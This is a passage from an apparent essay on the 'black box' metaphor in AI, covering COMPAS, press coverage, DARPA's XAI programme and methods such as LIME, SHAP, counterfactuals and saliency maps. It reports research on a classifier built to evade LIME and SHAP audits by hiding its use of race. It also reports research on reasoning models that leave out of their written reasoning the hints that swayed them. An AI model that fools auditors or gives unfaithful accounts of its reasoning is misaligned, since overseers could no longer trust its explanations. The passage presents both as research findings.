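| Of those flagged as risky, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a bad score. Northpointe replied by citing the third row, which shows that black and white defendants with bad scores reoffended at about the same rate.

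Both sides had their figures right, and the reason is arithmetic. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 300 will reoffend. A tool catches 60% of the future offenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people, so it must flag 500 in all, and 200 of the 500 harmless people get a bad score (40%). In the second it correctly flags 180, so it flags 300 in all, and 120 of the 700 harmless people get a bad score (17%). Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

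false alarm rate = (r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − v) / v) × c

Here r is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same v and c but different r, their false alarm rates must differ. This holds whether the predictions come from a secret formula, a published table or a judge's instinct. Publishing the COMPAS formula would therefore not have settled the dispute, which was about what a fair score should equalise.

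The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody could challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

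The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers on his own questionnaire and the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also ordered that the scores come with a written warning to judges that the company treats its method as a trade secret, that nobody had yet completed a study checking the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

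The lack of a Wisconsin study was probably a bigger problem than the secrecy of the formula. The state could have commissioned a study at any time to compare old scores with later arrests, as ProPublica did for Florida, and Northpointe would not have had to reveal anything.

Northpointe also disclosed most of the formula for COMPAS's violent reoffending score. Its guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum of five things, omitting only the weights: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of breaking the terms of supervision. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid then showed in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that courts gained little accuracy by using a secret formula. A logistic regression they fitted to the Florida data, using only age and number of previous convictions, was right 66.8% of the time, compared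 with 65.4% for COMPAS. They also recruited 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. The majority votes were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same thousand cases.

Equal accuracy does not prove that COMPAS works the way the two-factor formula does, since a complicated model can easily be no more accurate than a simple one. The practitioners' guide is better evidence of how COMPAS works. Together, the guide and the accuracy result leave little doubt that an ordinary defence lawyer with the weights and a calculator could have followed the calculation.

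Some commentators nevertheless treated the case as a warning about machines that nobody can understand. In a 2017 Wired article, *Courts Are Using AI to Sentence Criminals. That Must Stop Now*, Jason Tashea discussed Loomis and then turned to neural networks. He imagined an engineer on the witness stand who could describe a network's design, inputs and outputs but not how it had reached its decision. That is a good concern to raise about some future tool, but an engineer from Northpointe could have explained how the company's tool reached its results. A trade secret claim kept that explanation out of court.

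The confusion could lead to the wrong remedy. A legislature that believes scoring tools are inherently impossible to understand may fund research or ban them, when the formula is short and it could refuse to buy from a company that hides it. Refusing was practical at the time because a rival tool that judges use before trial, the Public Safety Assessment, scores nine facts about a person, and the foundation behind it published the points for each.

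### Magazine features on deep learning

Science journalists who used the phrase in these years were mostly writing about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and they generally used it to mean that a system was complex. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, published in Nature in October 2016 and reprinted in Scientific American, begins in 1991 with Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student who was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee, using his own driving as the example. One day the Humvee swerved when it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He could read every number in the network he had built, but he could not explain the swerve from them. After extensive tests of the network's responses to different pictures, he found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge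 had no grass. Pomerleau talked of opening the black box, but he found the fault by studying how the network responded to inputs, without looking inside it, as Ashby recommended.

Castelvecchi also explained that the numbers are hard to read because a network spreads what it has learned over many connections, so no fact is stored in one place. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave the example of a network trained on old mammograms, which might learn to recognise early signs of breast cancer that no doctor knows about. Even if the network was usually right, a healthy woman would then have to decide whether to have surgery based on a risk factor that nobody could name.

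Press complaints about opaque AI also included cases where people lacked the training to understand a model. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) opened with Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher who could not explain a model he had built to his client, an insurance company, because its staff had not studied machine learning. Patient teaching might have helped them, but it would not have been enough for the neural networks that the article discussed next.

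*The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), the best-known article of the period, described Deep Patient in MIT Technology Review. A team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained this network on the records of about 700,000 people. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to foresee, but its makers could not say how it did so. "We can build these models," said Joel Dudley, who led the team, "but we don't know how they work." The article was more careful than its title, because it expressly distinguished deep learning, "a particularly dark black box", from the models that already helped to decide parole and loans. Anyone with access to those models could understand how they reached their results. Discussions of COMPAS tended to blur this distinction.

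Knight overstated one point by writing that no machine had ever before worked in ways its creators did not understand. Minsky and Weizenbaum had said decades earlier that ordinary programs worked in such ways. Passig had noticed claims like Knight's in The Verge and Scientific American, and thought they gave readers the false impression that software had been easy to understand until very recently.

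The article's claim became cruder as other outlets repeated it. Its subheading had said that no one really knows how "the most advanced algorithms" do what they do. A republished version was titled *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*, and the rest of the headline said this of artificial intelligence as a whole. Big Think's *Even AI Creators Don’t Understand How Complex AI Works* retold the article after a passage about a deity at the controls. Sixteen days after Knight's article, MIT Technology Review itself published a piece on software that detects skin cancer, which AHRQ PSNet lists under its original title, *Deep learning is a black box, but health care won't mind* (2017). When Cliff Kuang wrote about the subject in the New York Times Magazine that year, he could already refer to "what's often called the 'black box' problem". IAPP, an association of privacy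 professionals, quoted the passage to its members.

The headlines of these articles give some support to the complaint that the phrase hid progress, but the articles themselves do not. Both Castelvecchi and Knight described at length how researchers were running networks in reverse to see which features they had learned. Knight concluded from the resulting pictures that deep learning "need not be entirely inscrutable". Anyone who read the articles to the end in 2017 would have known about the main research of the day, though many people presumably saw only the headlines.

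### Google's chief executive on television

By 2023 company leaders were using the phrase about their own products. On 16 April, the American programme 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, about Bard, its new chatbot (AIwire, *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, 2023). The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that one Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai then said that people in the field call an aspect of this a black box, and that "you can't quite tell why it said this". He added that they had some ideas and that their understanding was improving.

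Pichai was referring to the complexity of language models, and he was right in general, but Bengali was a poor example. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, lists Bengali in a published table of its training data. BuzzFeed News gave the share as 0.026%, while Fox News reported 0.006%. PaLM learned from about 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), so these shares amount to about 200 million and nearly 50 million tokens of Bengali, respectively.

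Google told BuzzFeed News that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It said it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, and the model had learned to translate between them without being taught to. Pichai had said in 2022 that PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), by the Google researchers Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster, found that more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, in at least 44 languages, had got into PaLM's training text by accident. Smaller models trained without such text translated worse, although the effect shrank as the models grew, so the pairs explained only part of PaLM's ability to translate.

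Pelley asked Pichai why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to this reply. In a blog post that RICentral quotes, she wrote that people who give this answer are trying to evade accountability or to sell their system as something magical and autonomous.

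### What German-language newspapers meant by it

*Looking inside the black box*, the German-language press study that sorted uses of the phrase into four categories, gives a broader picture of ordinary usage than famous articles do. The study searched a newspaper database and found 5,264 articles from 2020 to 2022 that used the phrase. It then took a random sample of eight articles from each month, for a total of 288 from 126 publications, and analyzed them closely. For each use, it recorded the subject, the associations suggested by the surrounding words, and whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative. One use could count under several subjects.

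| Subject | Codings |
|---|---|
| Finance and business | 90 |
| Transport | 58 |
| Politics | 45 |
| Artificial intelligence | 43 |
| Covid-19 | 30 |
| People and groups | 28 |
| Science and technology | 26 |
| Law | 17 |
| Biological and mental processes | 17 |

AI accounts for about one in eight codings, fewer than transport, where the phrase usually meant a crash recorder. The most common association overall was lack of knowledge, with 159 codings. In articles about AI, it came second to what the researchers call traceability, meaning the writer wanted someone to be able to follow how a decision was made. The tone was negative in 33 of the 43 AI cases, though some cases counted under two tones. Several writers treated the black box as something to avoid or fix, and one trade magazine assured readers that suitable tools could make a neural network understandable.

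The term "black box" came to AI from engineering, and some journalists then used it to describe other institutions in terms of AI. A Swiss tabloid called the country's highest court a black box and compared it to social media algorithms that even their programmers no longer understand.

The numbers are rough. The researchers agreed on codings by discussion and did not test whether two people working separately would have coded an article the same way. The database held many business publications, which they think inflated the count for finance. Taking eight articles from every month also gives a quiet month as much weight as a busy one. ChatGPT appeared only a month before the period ended, so the study covers the press just before AI became daily news. The study supports the view that journalists who called AI a black box were usually asking for explanations, but nobody measured whether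 readers or legislators picked up the demand from them.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. The study did not count uses of "black box", but reporters who depend so heavily on companies for their subjects may well adopt the companies' descriptions too.

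### Mystery as an excuse

Campolo and Crawford (2020) made a more academic version of Bender's complaint in *Enchanted Determinism*. They argued that people describe deep learning as so accurate that its outputs are practically facts, but also as so mysterious that nobody can explain where those outputs come from. The claims of accuracy give the system authority, while the mystery protects its makers from having to justify it.

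One of their cases was a 2018 experiment by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, in which a program classified men in photographs from a dating site as gay or straight. Given a photograph of one gay man and one of a straight man, it correctly distinguished them 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that the program had detected effects of prenatal hormones on the shape of the face. Other researchers, Mitchell among them, soon offered a more ordinary explanation, that gay and straight people in such pictures differ on average in make-up, glasses and camera angle. The talk of superhuman insight did damage by lending scientific authority to an old prejudice and making the ordinary explanation harder to see.

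In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that no software is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, so others can ask what that purpose was, what the designers assumed, and whether the results match. A company that puts a system into use has judged it fit for that use, he reasoned, and must have had some basis for that judgment. If outsiders cannot find out what the basis was, it is because the company has the power to refuse to tell them. Kroll concluded that policymakers should never accept that some systems must be inscrutable.

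Kroll's argument is entirely right for COMPAS but needs qualifying for Deep Patient. Dudley's team had access to every weight, with no trade secret in the way, and still could not supply the explanation that doctors would want. Kroll could fairly answer that the team knew what the network was for and could measure how often it was right. But a doctor needs more than that before changing a patient's drugs, and it would not have warned Pomerleau about the bridge. The technical difficulty is therefore real, even for people with nothing to hide. Kroll's argument still holds on responsibility, because a company that cannot explain its system has nonetheless chosen to release it.

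There is much less evidence that calling a system a black box helps anyone avoid responsibility. Northpointe kept its formula out of court by claiming it as property, and saying that nobody could understand it would not have helped. Pichai was immediately criticized for his answer to Pelley. Air Canada argued in a small-claims case that it was not liable for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal member called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Ellie Dobson, a data scientist, told Castelvecchi that if an interest rate decision went wrong, the Bank of England could not reply that "the black box made me do it". The excuse probably works better where nobody challenges it, such as at a customer service desk, but those exchanges leave no record to study.

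The critics also disagree about what would help. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, questioned whether opening a black box would ever be enough, and listed ten limits of transparency as a way of holding systems to account. Several apply to Loomis. If he had received the weights, he would have learned that his age and record counted against him, but he could not have changed the formula or the sentence. Disclosure can bury the important fact among thousands of others, as in Pasquale's example of the 30 million pages. It can also go out of date, because a company may change the program a week after an inspection. *Transparent to whom?*, also published in 2018, adds that disclosure achieves nothing without an audience able and willing to criticise what it reveals.

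These are good arguments for doing more than disclosure, but weaker arguments against disclosure itself. ProPublica was the critical audience that the second paper calls for, and it could do its work because it obtained the scores under Florida's public records law.

Passig looked instead at how engineers cope with systems that nobody fully understands. Since the 1960s some aircraft have passed the pilot's movements through software, which could kill everyone on board if it failed. Manufacturers therefore install two, three or four versions, written by separate teams and run partly on different hardware. If two out of three agree, they overrule the third, so nobody has to understand all the code. Passig gave two reasons why scoring programs are rarely built this way. A faulty score harms people one at a time, and they seldom discover that they have the same complaint, whereas a faulty airliner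 kills many people at once. Prisoners also cannot choose another risk score the way passengers can choose another airline. Neither reason depends on whether the software is transparent, which suggests that the black box metaphor directs attention to the wrong part of the problem.

### Human judgment is opaque too

Pichai was repeating an old argument. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Castelvecchi that scientists trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* acknowledges that doctors cannot always explain their own judgments either. Yet many people put the burden of proof on the machine because it is new.

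John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues made the argument most carefully in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). They reviewed evidence that people often do not know why they decide as they do. In a classic 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

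Zerilli and colleagues thought that automated decisions should be explained with the same sort of reasons people expect from officials. When a judge refuses bail, people ask for reasons, such as that the defendant has fled before, and consider whether those reasons are good. They don't ask how the judge's brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues thought that demands to see a program's inner workings hold programs to a higher standard than officials, without much benefit to the person concerned.

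One objection is that a person's stated reasons do more than report a cause. A judge who gives a reason in public commits herself to it. Lawyers can cite it in the next case, and a higher court can overturn the decision if the reason is bad. A reason printed by a program binds nobody unless an organisation agrees to take responsibility for it. A flaw in COMPAS also affected every court that bought it, whereas one judge's odd habits affect only one courtroom.

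In another respect, a scoring program is easier to examine than a judge. If the company allows it, a researcher can change only a defendant's age and run the program again in a few seconds, whereas a judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh. Pichai's comparison is therefore a fair reply to somebody who wants machines to be more transparent than people, but a poor one to Pelley's question about why Google had released the system. Societies let people make important decisions only with training, supervision and courts of appeal, and chatbots had very few such safeguards in April 2023.

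## 2016 to 2022: research on explaining predictions from outside

On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme. According to the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the programme was meant to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a program's recommendation. DARPA added in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this user would know the subject well but not be an expert in machine learning.

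DARPA put the problem down to AI's success. Programs of MYCIN's generation could list their steps, but they were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. The methods that replaced them worked better and were "more opaque". The call suggested three strategies:

- Deep explanation: change how networks are built or trained, so that their parts correspond to things people recognise.
- Interpretable models: train something more readable instead. One of DARPA's examples was a list of rules for predicting strokes, whose authors included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.
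- Model induction: experiment with any model "as a black box" and infer an approximate, readable copy.

DARPA therefore used the metaphor from the start of the programme, but to describe a way of working, much as Ashby had, and did not build the whole programme on it. The term "explainable artificial intelligence" was also older than the programme, having appeared in a 2004 paper, cited in DARPA's call, about a US Army training game. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation.

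DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, a budget document from February 2018, lists $11.1 million for XAI in the 2017 financial year. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for about $26 million for 2020. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven teams, said its contract was worth close to $8 million. Its system added or removed a concept that a person would recognise, recorded how a network's output changed, and used the results to explain what caused the output.

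The same budget papers suggest that DARPA did not treat explanation as a guarantee of safety, a habit critics have complained about. It ran a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, which grew out of XAI and funded mathematical verification, simulation and monitoring to keep learning systems within safe limits. The programme's 2019 budget was $17.5 million, nearly as much as XAI's.

By July 2021 the XAI teams had tested their systems on 12,700 people, according to Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. In a retrospective published that year, the programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. Academic interest had grown much faster than the programme. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) found more than 300 papers from seven years of major AI conferences that introduced methods of explanation.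 A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing.

### LIME: a simple copy near one case

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that three researchers at the University of Washington had released six months before the call. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) began *Why Should I Trust You?* by observing that machine-learning models "remain mostly black boxes". LIME explains a model's predictions without examining its internal workings. Like TREPAN in the 1990s, it copies a model by querying it, but it copies only the model's behaviour near one case.

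Suppose that a program sorts messages by whether they come from a discussion group on atheism or one on Christianity, and someone wants to know why it chose atheism for a particular message. LIME works as follows:

1. Break the message into parts that a person recognises, in this case its words.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some words deleted at random.
3. Get the program's score for every copy.
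4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few words that best reproduces the scores, with errors on the closest copies counting most.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and π is the measure of closeness. L is the total of π × (f − g)² over all the copies, so it is large when g disagrees with f near the case in question. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g that used more than a fixed number of words.

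Here is an invented case with two words:

| Words left in the message | Score for atheism |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "God" | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.95 |
| "God" only | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.45 |

All four scores equal 0.45 + 0.50 × Posting − 0.05 × God, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The program classified the text as atheism because it contains the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion.

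Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that was right on 94% of held-out messages, and found that it relied on the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the pattern was real in the data but useless elsewhere. Unlike the pneumonia researchers, they did not need a readable model to find it, and nobody had to suspect the word in advance. LIME works best as a way to find faults that a developer can then confirm and fix.

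LIME has limits, some of which its inventors acknowledged. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture explains the label, because the colour is everywhere. The explanation also depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses around the input. If a bank refuses everyone who earns under £20,000 and ignores income above that, a narrow neighbourhood around an applicant on £50,000 shows that income makes no difference, while a wide one shows that it does. Both results are true of the region they cover. Because LIME alters copies of the input at random, two runs can also produce different lists of words. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in its explanations and argued that users should not overlook them.

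A dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies of an input that LIME uses to explain a prediction. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that judged real defendants in the Florida COMPAS data purely by race. LIME's altered copies often have combinations of features that no real person has, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. When the detector found one, the classifier switched to a harmless feature, and LIME reported that feature as the reason for decisions that depended entirely on race. The trick worked somewhat less well against SHAP, the other popular method. An auditor who submitted pairs of realistic defendants differing only in race would have caught it.

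### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods all explained a prediction as a starting value plus or minus an amount for each feature. They wanted a principled way to set those amounts, and used one that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 for game theory. Shapley's method divides a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

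Suppose a bank's model gives applicants a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. If the bank knows nothing about an applicant, the score is 0.2, the average. If it knows only her income, the score is 0.5. If it knows only her debt, the score is 0.1, and if it knows both, 0.6. (Debt looks bad by itself, but alongside a good income it may suggest a record of repaying loans.) SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the changes:

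| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.2 to 0.5: +0.3 | 0.5 to 0.6: +0.1 |
| Debt, then income | 0.1 to 0.6: +0.5 | 0.2 to 0.1: −0.1 |
| Average | +0.4 | 0 |

So income gets 0.4, debt gets 0, and 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 gives the applicant's score of 0.6. With more features, the amount for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

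where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these amounts meet three conditions. The amounts must add up to the actual prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's amount must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's original setup can violate these conditions. A fit that gave equal weight to the four cases above would also assign 0.4 to income and 0 to debt, but its formula would give the applicant 0.55 instead of 0.6. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes LIME's procedure yield the Shapley values exactly.

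The proof gave SHAP a standing that LIME lacked, but some users have taken it to guarantee more than it does. The three conditions ensure that credit is divided consistently among the features, but they do not determine what the resulting numbers mean. In the example, debt gets 0 even though it moves the score in both orderings, because the two movements cancel. An applicant who concluded that her debt had no effect would be badly misled, since her score would be 0.1 worse if the bank knew her income but not her debt. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues later showed how general the problem is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently rich classes of model, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting whether a small change in a feature would alter the output.

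SHAP also needs a way to calculate a prediction from her income alone, even though the model requires both income and debt. It usually fills in the missing debt with values from other people in the data and averages the results. If the program treats income and debt as unrelated, it will score some very unrealistic combinations of the two, which is the weakness Slack and colleagues exploited. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, too many to calculate in full, so in practice programs estimate the SHAP values from a sample or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

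### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the outcome

A rejected loan applicant probably cares more about what would have got her the loan than about how much each factor contributed to her score. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who worked in Britain on law, ethics and machine learning, proposed telling applicants this. For example, someone earning £30,000 would be told that the bank refused her because of her income and would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

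To find such a statement, a program looks for a new case x′ that is close to the real case x but gets the desired result y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the search settles on a case whose result is close enough to y′.

The explanation then depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose a bank lends when income in thousands of pounds, minus five times the number of missed payments, is at least 35. An applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments scores 20. She would qualify with £45,000 and the same record, or with £35,000 and no missed payments. If £1,000 and one missed payment each count as one step, the clean record is nearer (7 steps against 15). If a missed payment counts as ten steps, the larger salary is nearer (15 against 25). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell scaled each feature by how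 much it typically varies between people. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't account for changes a person cannot make, such as undoing a missed payment.

Anyone with black-box access can check a counterfactual, unlike a LIME explanation, by submitting the altered case and seeing whether the decision changes. Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. When the three researchers tried their method on a model that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the student's race. But each counterfactual shows only one way to reach one different outcome, so counterfactuals would be poor at finding a fault that nobody suspected.

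The black box image can also lead researchers to study what can be explained without looking inside. In "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked what a person could learn while the box stayed closed. Their proposal soon entered debates about privacy law.

### Saliency maps and the randomised network

For pictures, the most popular explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly affected a network's prediction. The simplest kind measures how much the network's score for a label such as "dog" would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. The procedure used to train networks can calculate this for every pixel in one pass from the output back to the input. This requires white-box access, although the map does not show the steps between input and output.

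Slopes can understate how much an input matters. In the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a), the output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a = 2 the slope is therefore 0, even though a is the only reason the output is not 0. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, fixes this by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Another method, guided backpropagation, discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives much crisper pictures.

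A saliency map's crispness turned out to be a poor reason to trust it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers had often judged these methods by visual appeal, and devised two tests that did not depend on it. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The randomised network no longer recognises anything, so a map that explains what the original network learned should change completely. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

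Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for clothing and handwritten digits. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed: the plain slopes and Grad-CAM, which produces a blurry map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation failed both tests, and its maps barely changed when the weights became random. In the digits experiment, several methods still traced a neat zero for a network that could identify digits no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which is software that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined would naturally think that the network had found it, but the outline might have come from the picture alone.

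*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these tests depend on the images used. A handwritten zero is the only thing in its image, so nearly any map will highlight it, whatever the network has learned. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the 2021 paper used images made of several objects or parts of objects, so that a trained network and a random one should attend to different places. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The objection is fair, and a failed test therefore does not prove a method worthless. But it does little to restore confidence in the original maps, because a user with one image and one map still cannot tell whether the map depends on the network.

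### When methods disagree

By 2022 a developer could quickly get half a dozen explanations of the same prediction, and they often conflicted. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they counted as a disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to define ways of measuring it. If LIME ranks a borrower's top three features as income, debt and age, and SHAP ranks them as income, job and debt, both lists include income and debt, but only income has the same position in each. The methods may also disagree about whether a feature helped or hurt the borrower.

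The researchers applied such measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets: criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed, and disagreed more as the models became more complex. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, many relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring the method they knew best.

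The loan example shows how methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Debt contributes −0.1 if it comes before income and +0.1 if it comes after, and SHAP averages these to 0. A method that deletes one feature at a time from the finished application would report +0.1. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed formally in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that eight popular methods all fit a simple function to the model near one case, but differ in what they count as near and how they measure error. They also proved that no method can be best for every neighbourhood. Someone who asks only why the model made a decision has not specified which of these things they want to know, so the answer depends on the software they use.

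Users can now ask a chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation can omit what influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested such explanations with a design that resembles the randomisation test. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint must have influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The written reasoning was fluent and relevant in the other cases too, so, as with a crisp saliency map, a plausible explanation was not evidence of an accurate one.

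### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, whose rule lists DARPA had cited in 2016, thought that much of this research was solving the wrong problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model on every case, nobody would need the original model. Otherwise, like TREPAN's trees, it gets some cases wrong, and the user does not know which. One of her examples was a pair of saliency maps for the same photograph of a husky. One supposedly showed why the network labeled the picture a husky and the other why it might label it a flute, but the maps looked almost the same.

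Developers usually reply that readable models predict less well. DARPA's 2016 call stated that "there is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had softened this to "there seems to be", but their graph showed deep learning as the most accurate method and decision trees as the most explainable. The graph was "notional", meaning it plotted no measurements. Rudin reprinted it and labelled it fictional.

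Her own evidence came mainly from data in tables. On the Florida arrest records, a program that searches for the best short list of rules found this one:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
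- Otherwise, predict none.

The simple model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin expected such results to be common. Breiman had found that many models can fit the same data about equally well, and she thought that in such cases at least one of them would probably be simple. She accepted that finding it can take more computing and expert work than training an opaque model.

Later comparisons mostly support her for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets. The additive models are related to the one Caruana used on the pneumonia data. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model may still be less accurate in particular cases, and a bank with millions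 of customers may care about half a percentage point.

The argument is much weaker for pictures and language. Each column in a table means something, so a reader can understand a short rule about age or debt, but nobody can write a three-line rule over individually meaningless pixels that recognises a husky. Rudin and colleagues responded with *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as a wing, with parts of training photographs. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But it still uses an ordinary deep network to calculate how alike two wings are, and a person cannot follow that calculation. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that barely noticeable image compression could change which parts the network treated as similar. Language lacks even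 a partial substitute of this kind, since no model that a person can follow from beginning to end can translate a contract or hold a conversation.

### Explaining the model or replacing it

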